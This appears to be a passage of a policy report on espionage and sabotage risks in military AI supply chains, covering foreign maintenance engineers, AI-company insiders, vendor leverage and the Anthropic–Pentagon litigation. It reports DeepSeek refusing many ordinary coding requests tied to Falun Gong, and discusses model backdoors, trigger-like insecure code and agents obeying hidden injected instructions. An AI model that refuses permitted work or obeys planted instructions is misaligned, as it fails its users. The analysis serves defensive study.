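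The complaints about cost have substance. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a company with five employees was quoted just under $200,000 to cover assessment preparation, the assessor's fee and any fixes. By late October the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

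The suspension makes it harder to build AI rules on CMMC, because companies may overlook or hide their own weaknesses. Outside assessments would not have solved the whole problem, since they check how a company protects information, and a firm could pass and still sell poisoned images. Such rules can also take years to arrive. CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took effect only in November 2025.

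The Pentagon has made more progress through its general software rules. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. People must also approve any AI-written change to functions critical to security or safety. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the department must protect the systems that build and deliver software as critical infrastructure, and assess outside components for tampering and foreign influence.

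These rules address corrupted updates more directly than poisoned data. The record covers AI that helps produce software, but does not clearly extend to the images used to train a target detector.

Civilian purchasing rules have moved faster on requiring notice of model changes. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, issued a clause on language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause requires contractors to give notice of changes to a model, even if another company controls the model. The clause applies when the government buys a system built around a language model and puts government data into it or receives such data from it, so it would not cover a drone's image detector.

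## Foreign engineers with access to military systems

Contract rules bind companies, but individual engineers do the work. When a server running a military's model fails, an engineer has to log in, read the error messages and make changes. If that engineer lives abroad, a foreign government may be able to gain access to the system through them without breaking into the network.

### What a maintainer can see and change

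Engineers who keep a system running may never open a secret document, but they handle material that would help a spy or a saboteur.

| What the engineer handles | Value to a spy | Value to a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| System layout: the map of servers and connections | Where the sensitive files are and what protects them | Which failure would stop the most work |
| Credentials: passwords and keys | Entry to other parts of the system | Changes that appear to come from someone else |
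| Logs: the automatic record of activity | Who uses the system, when and for what | What the monitoring records and what it misses |
| Data samples copied to reproduce a fault | The data itself | A model for convincing false records |
| Scripts: short programs for routine repairs | A way to copy files in bulk | Changes to many machines at once |
| Updates | A hidden way back in | Replacement of a model's weights or code |

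This material can be unusually revealing in an AI system. Logs may include the questions that officers put to a chatbot, and a sudden run of questions about one port could hint at an unannounced operation. An engineer diagnosing why a detector fails on certain footage usually needs to see that footage. Harry Coker, a former senior executive at the CIA and the NSA, told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that foreign agencies could use what they learn from less sensitive systems to "swim upstream" to classified ones.

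Companies can limit foreign engineers' access by letting each one into only one part of the system for a few hours, and by encrypting stored files. But a computer usually has to decrypt data to process it, and an engineer repairing a fault needs enough information to find it.

### From access to harm

An intelligence service can plant an agent by sending one of its own people to apply for a job, or by recruiting an applicant beforehand. Vetting is most likely to work in these cases, because the connection already exists when the company hires, but it fails if the company does not know whom it is hiring. In June 2025 US prosecutors announced that a scheme placing North Korean remote workers in American companies under other people's identities had reached a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and that an overseas conspirator had taken technical data, some of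 it export-controlled. Such schemes mainly earn wages for the North Korean government, but this one shows that a false identity can get someone into a military supplier.

Other engineers are honest when they take the job and come under pressure later. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center told ProPublica that Chinese law lets officials collect data for any purpose they consider legitimate, and that a Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services. A background check at the time of hiring cannot detect this risk, because there is nothing yet to find. The risk depends on whether a government can detain the engineer, threaten relatives or close the employer's office.

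A hacker who steals an engineer's password or takes control of their laptop doesn't need the engineer's cooperation, so this can happen even to a loyal citizen working from Ohio. Working abroad can make the theft easier, because a government has more ways to reach a computer on its own territory. Otherwise the engineer's nationality is irrelevant, and the defence is to protect accounts and watch for unusual behaviour.

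All of these can look the same in the system's records, where a valid account appears to be doing maintenance. Banning staff in one country stops that country from planting or pressuring engineers there, but does little against its hackers.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive cloud data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Its cloud security rules state that "No Foreign persons may have such access." Microsoft nevertheless used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud for nearly a decade, as ProPublica revealed in July 2025.

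The arrangement dates from when federal agencies began moving their data from their own servers to commercial clouds. Pentagon officials asked Microsoft who would be working behind the scenes, and suggested that it hire US citizens to maintain the system. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with them, told ProPublica that the extra labour would have made the move too expensive. Having cleared Americans supervise the foreign staff was "the path of least resistance". Microsoft started using these supervisors around 2016.

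When someone needed technical support on a Microsoft cloud product, an engineer in China filed an online ticket to take the job, and a digital escort in the United States picked up the ticket. The two met on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall or installing a fix, and sent the commands. The escort then copied and pasted them into the government's cloud with limited inspection.

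The system covered data at the department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which is unclassified but includes material that directly supports military operations. ProPublica reported on cloud maintenance and did not describe any work on AI models. But a model that runs in such a cloud has its weights, logs and document store on the same kind of server.

Escorts often could not judge what they were entering. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. In January 2025 the staffing company Insight Global advertised an escort job paying $18 to $28 an hour, according to ProPublica's *How Microsoft's "Little Workaround" Created a Major Pentagon Threat*. The advertisement required a secret-level clearance but listed specific technical skills only as preferred. Many escorts were former military personnel who already had a clearance.

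Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Even 600 a month would be only 12 per escort, so the escorts' limited technical knowledge was probably a bigger problem than their workload. Federal guidelines on maintenance in restricted offices already called for escorts who were both cleared and technically qualified. Microsoft's escorts had clearances but did not always have the technical expertise.

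Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that a review process called Lockbox checked requests for safety. It also relied on automated code reviews. Insight Global said it tested applicants' technical abilities. The engineers did lack direct access, since only the escorts typed, but an escort who pastes commands without understanding them gives the engineer much the same control.

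The other safeguards deserve more weight, since reviews and logs could catch a crude attack. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, also thought that foreign engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. But he conceded that escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious, and said their presence provided a recording and a witness. These help investigators after an attack. The escort ProPublica interviewed was sure that someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but not that they would catch it before it caused damage.

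Crowley once asked a federal official whether only US citizens had written the code in a product from another supplier, such as IBM, and the official could not say. The government was inconsistent in accepting software from unknown programmers but not maintenance by foreigners. However, a supplier can test a product for months before release, whereas a maintenance command takes effect on a live system immediately.

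The official American definition of insider risk covers harm that someone does "wittingly or unwittingly" with authorised access (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*). Even a loyal escort who pasted in a malicious command would therefore be an insider threat.

### What the Pentagon knew

Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government. ProPublica then obtained the security plan that the company had submitted on 28 February 2025. The 125-page document says that a screened operator accompanies staff who have not passed screening. It does not mention China, foreign engineers, or that the escorts might work for a staffing company. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's IT, accepted the plan.

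A reader could easily have taken "non-screened personnel" to mean Americans still waiting for their paperwork. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, blamed officials for not asking exactly the right question, but also said Microsoft should admit it was wrong. The outside assessor, Kratos, was a weak independent check because Microsoft chose and paid it, as federal rules allow. Kratos denied that payment influenced its findings.

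The government also missed a direct warning. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, contacted a Defense Department hotline and several members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case that August and referred the matter to management. When ProPublica asked about escorts a year later, DISA's spokesman at first could not find anyone who had heard of them.

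Besides its work for the Pentagon, Microsoft used engineers in China, again with escorts, for a government cloud used by parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, ProPublica found. Amazon and Oracle said they used no China-based support for federal customers. Google said it had no escort programme and that staff on its sensitive systems met the government's citizenship, location and clearance rules.

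### The ban on China-based staff

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds within days of the first report. In August 2025 Hegseth said that the department had sent the company a letter documenting a "breach of trust". ProPublica's *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (2025) reported that the letter was milder than a cure notice, which can lead to termination of a contract. Hegseth also ordered an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code that the department didn't know about. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* reported that the department expected its other contractors to end any similar practice.

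Under new security requirements introduced in September, only people from "non-adversarial countries" may work on the department's cloud, and escorts must be technically qualified in the systems they give others access to, ProPublica reported. Providers must also log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country of origin, and every command run and setting changed.

The Defense Department does not exclude foreign engineers altogether. Hegseth wrote in July that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems. A month later, the department told ProPublica that using escorted engineers abroad "may be deemed an acceptable risk", depending partly on their country. It added that these engineers would be able to view a system but not operate it. Viewing is enough for espionage, since an engineer can memorise or photograph a network's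 layout.

In December 2025 Congress wrote the ban into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. According to ProPublica, the act orders Hegseth to deny people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea direct or indirect access to the department's cloud. The prohibition applies even if a US citizen supervises the work, according to *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, from the contracting research service GovWin IQ.

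Accounts differ on whom the law covers. GovWin IQ describes a ban on citizens of these countries, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes one on people physically located there. An engineer with a Chinese passport who lives in Seattle could not work on the system under GovWin IQ's reading but could under Nextgov's. The difference matters because Chinese police can reach someone in Shanghai much more easily than someone in Seattle.

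### No proven attack

Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer used the escort system for espionage or sabotage. ProPublica said it was difficult to tell whether any had. Coker called the access extremely valuable and wondered whether it might explain some of the attacks on US networks, but offered no evidence.

In 2023, Chinese hackers stole about 60,000 State Department emails from Microsoft's cloud. The government's Cyber Safety Review Board blamed the theft on Microsoft's security lapses, and its report did not mention escorts. Sherman and Coker, who both sat on the board, did not recall discussing them. The theft has no known link to the escorts, but the board never examined that route and so could hardly have ruled it out.

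The Pentagon's own investigation could have established more than ProPublica's reporting did, since sessions left records. When ProPublica asked about the findings, the department said it could not comment. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because investigators often keep both methods and findings confidential, even though a harmless result would have been easy to announce. ProPublica did establish that a serious weakness had lasted for years and that the department had not understood it.

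### Insiders at AI companies

As armed forces buy more of their AI from a few companies, those companies' employees become targets too. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the developers of the most advanced models, Defense One reported.

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another.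 According to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, while promoting the new company in China, Ding had an intern use a Google identity card to make Ding appear to be in the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, ruling that there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. According to the ruling, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Ding did develop an intent to "make money off the Chinese government", but not until months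 after he copied the files.

The theft convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Under American law, economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a Chinese company is not the Chinese government. Ding seems to have acted out of ambition rather than as a planted or coerced engineer, and a list of hostile governments would not reveal that motive. The stolen files could still have reached a state, because Ding planned to build computing systems in China and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai.

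A second case is still before the courts. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that staff had found it wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. The charge concerns illegal interception of conversations, not work for a foreign government.

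The recording device had been in place for about two days when staff found it on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. A recorder in such a room could capture product plans, and perhaps talks with military customers, without leaving a trace on the company's network, and controls on model weights and code would not have stopped it.

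### Pressure on AI suppliers

On 7 October, a few days before the arrest, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, warned in a letter to Hegseth and the White House budget director that an insider at an AI company could reveal military uses, steal model weights or insert a backdoor, IANS reported. Banks asked the Pentagon to find out how the companies control employees' access, which assets they consider most sensitive, and where their security falls short.

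Banks's letter cited the January espionage verdict against Ding, although the judge had overturned that part of the verdict seven weeks earlier. The letter named no new case of espionage at the Pentagon's AI suppliers. Its technical claim is still sound, because an employee who controls training or updates could plant a backdoor that tests miss.

Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had introduced a bill on the subject, S. 5601, on 29 September. It would require the largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights, and to confirm the information at least every 90 days. These suppliers would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute risk to national security, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill is in committee.

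It would apply to companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. It would cover the leading developers but miss most small firms that label images or adapt detectors, where one employee may control a larger share of the work.

The Pentagon also raised Anthropic's foreign employees as a security concern in a court declaration during its 2026 dispute with the company, which it had designated a supply-chain risk. An engineer with relatives in China may be open to pressure, but this does little to set Anthropic apart from its competitors. Ding worked at Google and Alfozan at OpenAI, and the Pentagon announced new AI agreements with both companies, among others, in May 2026. To justify treating one supplier differently, the department would have to show that that supplier's controls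 on foreign staff were weaker than its competitors'.

### Judging people by nationality

Public pressure for wider screening is growing. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, Amy Kremer, chair of the American advocacy group Humans First, argues that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose secrets without stealing a whole model, by learning what a company is working on and with whom.

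An engineer's nationality is somewhat informative about the risk of espionage, because states recruit and pressure the people they can reach. Suppose a company employs 10,000 engineers, 1,000 of them from a rival state, and that three of those 1,000 and two of the other 9,000 are spies. An engineer from the rival state is more than 13 times as likely to be a spy as one of the others. But if the company dismissed all 1,000, it would lose 997 honest engineers and keep two of the five spies. These numbers are invented, but any rare offence produces a similar trade-off.

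An engineer's location is a better test of espionage risk than citizenship or ancestry. A government can detain someone on its territory, seize a laptop or search an office, but it can do little of this to an emigrant. It can still threaten the emigrant's relatives, so moving abroad reduces the risk without removing it. The ban on maintenance from inside the rival state is therefore the best-supported part of the 2025 reforms.

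US investigators relied on weaker signs in the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage during President Trump's first term. The government charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent and then dropped nearly all the charges, Military Times reported. About 30% of the 77 cases concerned academics accused of not disclosing Chinese partners or funding, but often the rules did not require disclosure or the partners and funding did not exist. A jury convicted only one professor, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who had lied to Pentagon investigators about taking part in a Chinese recruitment programme. Lieber is American, so a screen based on Chinese nationality would not have flagged him.

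Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities says investigators mistook joint authorship for direct contact and old ties for current ones. Software can repeat these errors on a larger scale. A Republican-led House committee that used AI tools to look for Chinese ties in Pentagon-funded research named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays. The laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or US federal funding. The committee's report also treated a paper by a researcher with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded because the paper referred to work funded by the US military.

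The Pentagon also plans to screen academics automatically. Its current oversight is inadequate. The inspector general found two people overseeing more than 27,000 research awards, and about 80% of sampled Air Force funding transactions lacked documents that could reveal a conflict of interest. But if software wrongly flagged 1% of 27,000 awards, reviewers would have to clear the researchers on about 270 of them. David Cattler, who led the agency that vets people for security clearances, supports using such tools to find patterns but wants human analysts to judge context and intent. Collecting the missing documents would give reviewers better evidence than a surname or a list of co-authors.

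Screening that treats a whole nationality as suspect can also drive away people the military needs. Of about 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 87% were still in the United States in 2025. But among the conference's authors who had studied in China, the share still in China rose from about 30% in 2019 to 68% in 2025. China's own universities and companies have also become more attractive, so these figures do not prove that American suspicion caused the change. Still, the United States can no longer assume that foreign talent will come regardless of its rules.

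Citizenship also gives less protection than the rules imply. Pistillo and colleagues list American insiders who abused their access to US secrets. They include Robert Hanssen of the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency analyst Ana Montes, who spied for foreign governments, and the army analyst Chelsea Manning and the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, who gave documents to the press. These cases show that a background check can pass someone who later causes great harm, but not that foreigners would have been safer, because few foreigners ever get such access.

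Ding and Alfozan were both U.S. permanent residents before the conduct at issue, so both would have met the Defense Department's basic rule for handling sensitive cloud data. The 2025 law might have excluded Ding, depending on whether it applies to people by citizenship or by location, but it does not name Saudi Arabia.

The September 2025 requirements for a qualified escort and a complete log are checks on what an engineer does. If the department applied them to Americans too, they could expose a disloyal citizen or a hacker with a stolen account. That would cost more, because someone able to check a specialist's commands could usually earn far more than $18 an hour.

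## Foreign vendors, clouds and models

Qualified escorts and complete logs can restrain a disloyal engineer, but they do little when the vendor itself decides to act against its customer. A vendor might do so to enforce its terms, protect its reputation or follow its own government's orders. The harm it can do depends on the powers it keeps after the sale.

### What a supplier keeps

An army can stockpile shells and spare parts for its howitzers and keep firing for some time after the manufacturer stops cooperating. Software makes an army more dependent on its supplier. *Military Artificial Intelligence and Digital Sovereignty Towards Defence Without Dependence*, an essay in the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi, describes how modern defence systems need constant updates, cloud services and support, so a purchase becomes a long partnership. The customer has to stay with the supplier if changing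 would cost too much or interrupt operations.

| What the supplier keeps | Use for espionage | Use for sabotage | Use for pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access for maintenance | Copying files, weights and settings | Changing a running system | Refusing repairs |
| Usage data, such as logs and bills | Learning which units use the system, when and for what | Choosing the moment when a failure would hurt most | Threatening to publicise a controversial use |
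| Control of updates | Adding code that sends data out | Delivering a model with a backdoor | Withholding corrections and new versions |
| Power to withdraw service | Little direct use | Stopping the system in a crisis | Threatening to stop it |
| Duties to its own government | Handing over customers' data | Altering a product on official orders | Enforcing sanctions or export controls |

Which of these powers a supplier has depends on how it delivers the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has all of them. A company that hands over a model for use on a closed network cannot see the questions or switch the model off, but it still controls the next version.

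Usage data can be revealing even if the supplier never reads a message. If a headquarters sends about 400 questions a day to a hosted model, and chance moves that number by about 20 either way, a day with 600 would stand out. Real use varies more because of weekends and exercises, but a supplier with months of records would know those patterns too.

A foreign vendor's government may have legal power over the vendor. A Chinese company could hardly refuse its country's security services, and the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, infers that Beijing also sees AI exports as a source of leverage. American companies also face legal demands. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, told a French Senate inquiry under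 oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach the US government without French consent, but said this had never happened. American companies can fight such orders in court more easily than Chinese ones can, which reduces but does not remove the risk to their customers.

Smaller states accept these risks because they have few alternatives. Training a leading model takes specialists, good data and enormous computing power, and export controls restrict access to the best chips. The Belfer Center report explains that Google, Meta and OpenAI once banned military use of their models and later lifted the bans, which let smaller states license models they could not build. Buyers have to allow for the companies changing their terms again.

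### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians.

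Smith said Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's content. The reviewers used Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, and found evidence that supported parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. A customer that encrypted every recording would still have left most of those records.

The Guardian also reported that the unit moved its data out within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. The cut-off therefore probably did little military damage, and Microsoft said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. A customer with no warning, or nowhere else to put its data, would be worse off. Other companies will probably use the same power for reasons that supporters of Microsoft's decision like less.

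### Palantir in Europe

European arguments over Palantir mostly concern access to data. Germany's cyber commander ruled out buying Maven over this concern, while NATO and Poland bought it, and Britain announced a defence partnership with the company in September 2025. In late 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik reported on an internal army study, which found that the army could not rule out US authorities accessing data in Palantir's systems. Palantir disputes such claims.

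Nobody has publicly shown that Palantir passed a European military's data to the US government. Critics worry about what an American company could do, or what a court or agency could make it do. That is a reasonable concern when choosing a system that would hold a country's war plans, but it applies to almost any American software that handles unencrypted data.

Buyers can check for some of these risks. The Bavarian police had a Fraunhofer research institute examine the source code of their Palantir system, and in 2023 the institute reported finding no backdoors. Such a review is much better evidence than a company's assurance, but it covers only the version examined.

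### Nvidia in China

China has the same worry about American hardware. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. A backdoor here means a hidden way to access or control the chip, not a backdoor in a model's behaviour. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in advanced chips, and remarks by American experts that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

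The regulator published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and its security chief, David Reber, wrote that building them in would be a gift to hackers. Beijing also had a commercial reason to spread doubt, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

The suspicion had some basis, though. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include location verification. That is a much more limited feature than a shutdown switch, but a government that can require one could require the other. A chip is also harder for a buyer to inspect than source code, because a small added circuit is very hard to spot among billions of transistors.

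### Hosted services and models run locally

A military can avoid several of these powers by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. With a hosted service, every question goes to outside computers, and the supplier can replace the model overnight or close the account. A downloaded model stays the same, and questions stay on the military's computers as long as the surrounding software makes no outside connections.

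But a downloaded model keeps everything its developer trained into it. That may include political slants, weak resistance to hostile instructions or a backdoor, which testers cannot reliably rule out. The user also has to find and fix faults without the developer's help.

The best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese, so a state that wants the strongest model it can run itself has to consider one from a country that many militaries treat as a rival. Zona Militar, an Argentine defence site, warns of deliberate sabotage, saying the Chinese model DeepSeek could become a "sleeper agent" that misleads its operators at a critical moment, but it cites no test results or signs of tampering.

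In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported on its tests of DeepSeek-R1. It used a downloaded copy so that any filters on DeepSeek's website would not affect the results. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 different settings, such as who the customer was, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. When the requests contained no politically sensitive words, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%.

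The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied.

CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the flaws. Its researchers thought that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have taught it to link certain words with bad behaviour in general. The Tibet effect would then be an accident, but it would still work like a weak trigger, and a buyer who tested only neutral requests would miss it. For most buyers, the more immediate problem is that 19% of the programs had serious flaws without any trigger.

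The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones in September 2025.

| Test | Result for DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Hostile instructions hidden in an AI agent's task | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey them as agents using leading American models |
| Openly harmful requests with a common trick for bypassing safeguards | The same DeepSeek model complied with 94%, against 8% for the American models |
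| False or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's positions | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American models |

The centre belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. Newer Chinese models may also do better or worse than these. The first result matters most for a military, because an agent that reads outside documents will encounter text written by an enemy. Any outsider could exploit this weakness without help from DeepSeek or the Chinese state, which makes it different from a backdoor. Running the model locally would keep the military's questions private but would not make the agent harder to mislead.

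Fine-tuning might reduce the political slant, and users could measure the result because, unlike with a hidden trigger, they know which questions to ask.

### Morocco's submission to the United Nations

Running a model locally also takes engineers, data centres and reliable networks, which many armed forces lack. The Kingdom of Morocco's *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, submitted to the United Nations in 2025, describes this gap from the perspective of a state that is not a leading AI power. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024.

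In its submission, Morocco lists technological dependence among the technical challenges of military AI, and mostly means dependence on the technology itself. Officers who let software plan all their logistics may forget how to do it themselves. Morocco compares this with celestial navigation, which armed forces nearly forgot once they had GPS and then missed when an enemy could jam the signal.

The submission also warns about dependence on infrastructure. Military AI needs communications links, databases and powerful computers, all of which an enemy can destroy, jam or sabotage. An army that builds its whole command chain around them could be paralysed if it loses them. The submission gives the example of a faulty update that stops an autonomous vehicle. It recommends that armed forces always have a "Plan B", either without AI or with a backup system, and practise working by hand, as airline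 pilots still learn to fly without the autopilot.

This part of the submission does not mention foreign suppliers or espionage, but its advice also applies to a supplier that refuses service. A headquarters that can plan a convoy by hand can keep working without the supplier, just as it can when its network is jammed. Manual skills would not help against a supplier that copies data, since the system would keep working and nobody would have a reason to switch to manual methods.

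Elsewhere Morocco warns that enemies may poison a system's data. It also argues that poorer states will fall behind without shared knowledge, regulated technology transfer and help with training data scientists. It suggests partnerships with private companies, provided the two sides negotiate the ownership and confidentiality of defence data well. A state with few specialists negotiates at a disadvantage because it depends more on the company and is less able to check its promises.

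### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most detailed public record of a conflict over supplier control involves an American company, Anthropic, and its own government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out a history that the two sides mostly agree on. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received an agreement worth up to $200 million.

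Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

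On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designations, under two laws, followed on 3 March.

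The Pentagon mainly argued that the limits amounted to a veto over military operations. Undersecretary Emil Michael wrote that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. According to Michael, Anthropic had said that the department would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits, and an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation.

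Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote that a critical vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). This argument doesn't assume that Anthropic would sabotage anything, and it is the strongest form of the Pentagon's case because an officer needs to know before a mission whether a tool will work. But the argument supports choosing another supplier, which Anthropic never contested, more clearly than it supports a security designation.

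### The August ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under Section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the Defense Department's most sensitive information systems. The law defines the risk as one that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that Congress aimed the law at covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms.

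Evidence about Anthropic's access to its model undermined the Pentagon's original fear. Once Anthropic hands the model over to the department or its main contractor, the company cannot see the questions, change the model or shut it down. The model does not update itself, so an update requires replacing it completely with a new version, which cloud providers and the department test first. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it.

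The government then dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many defence technology companies could slip something into an update unnoticed, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. The department's tests could miss a backdoor, so the technical worry is sound, but it applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

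Lin also found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here". Weeks later, officials were discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity.

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. Hegseth had also skipped required steps, including explaining to Congress why milder measures would not work. The government conceded that no law allowed the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

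According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told the court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. A company intent on sabotage could have hidden a flaw in that software. The department said it could prohibit such use separately.

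### The September ruling

Anthropic had challenged the other designation at the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, citing the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

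On 25 September those two judges formed the majority that upheld the exclusion. They applied Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has similar but broader wording. The National Law Review and other legal commentators say this difference in wording mainly explains the two rulings.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
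| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Whether the law requires a bad motive | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

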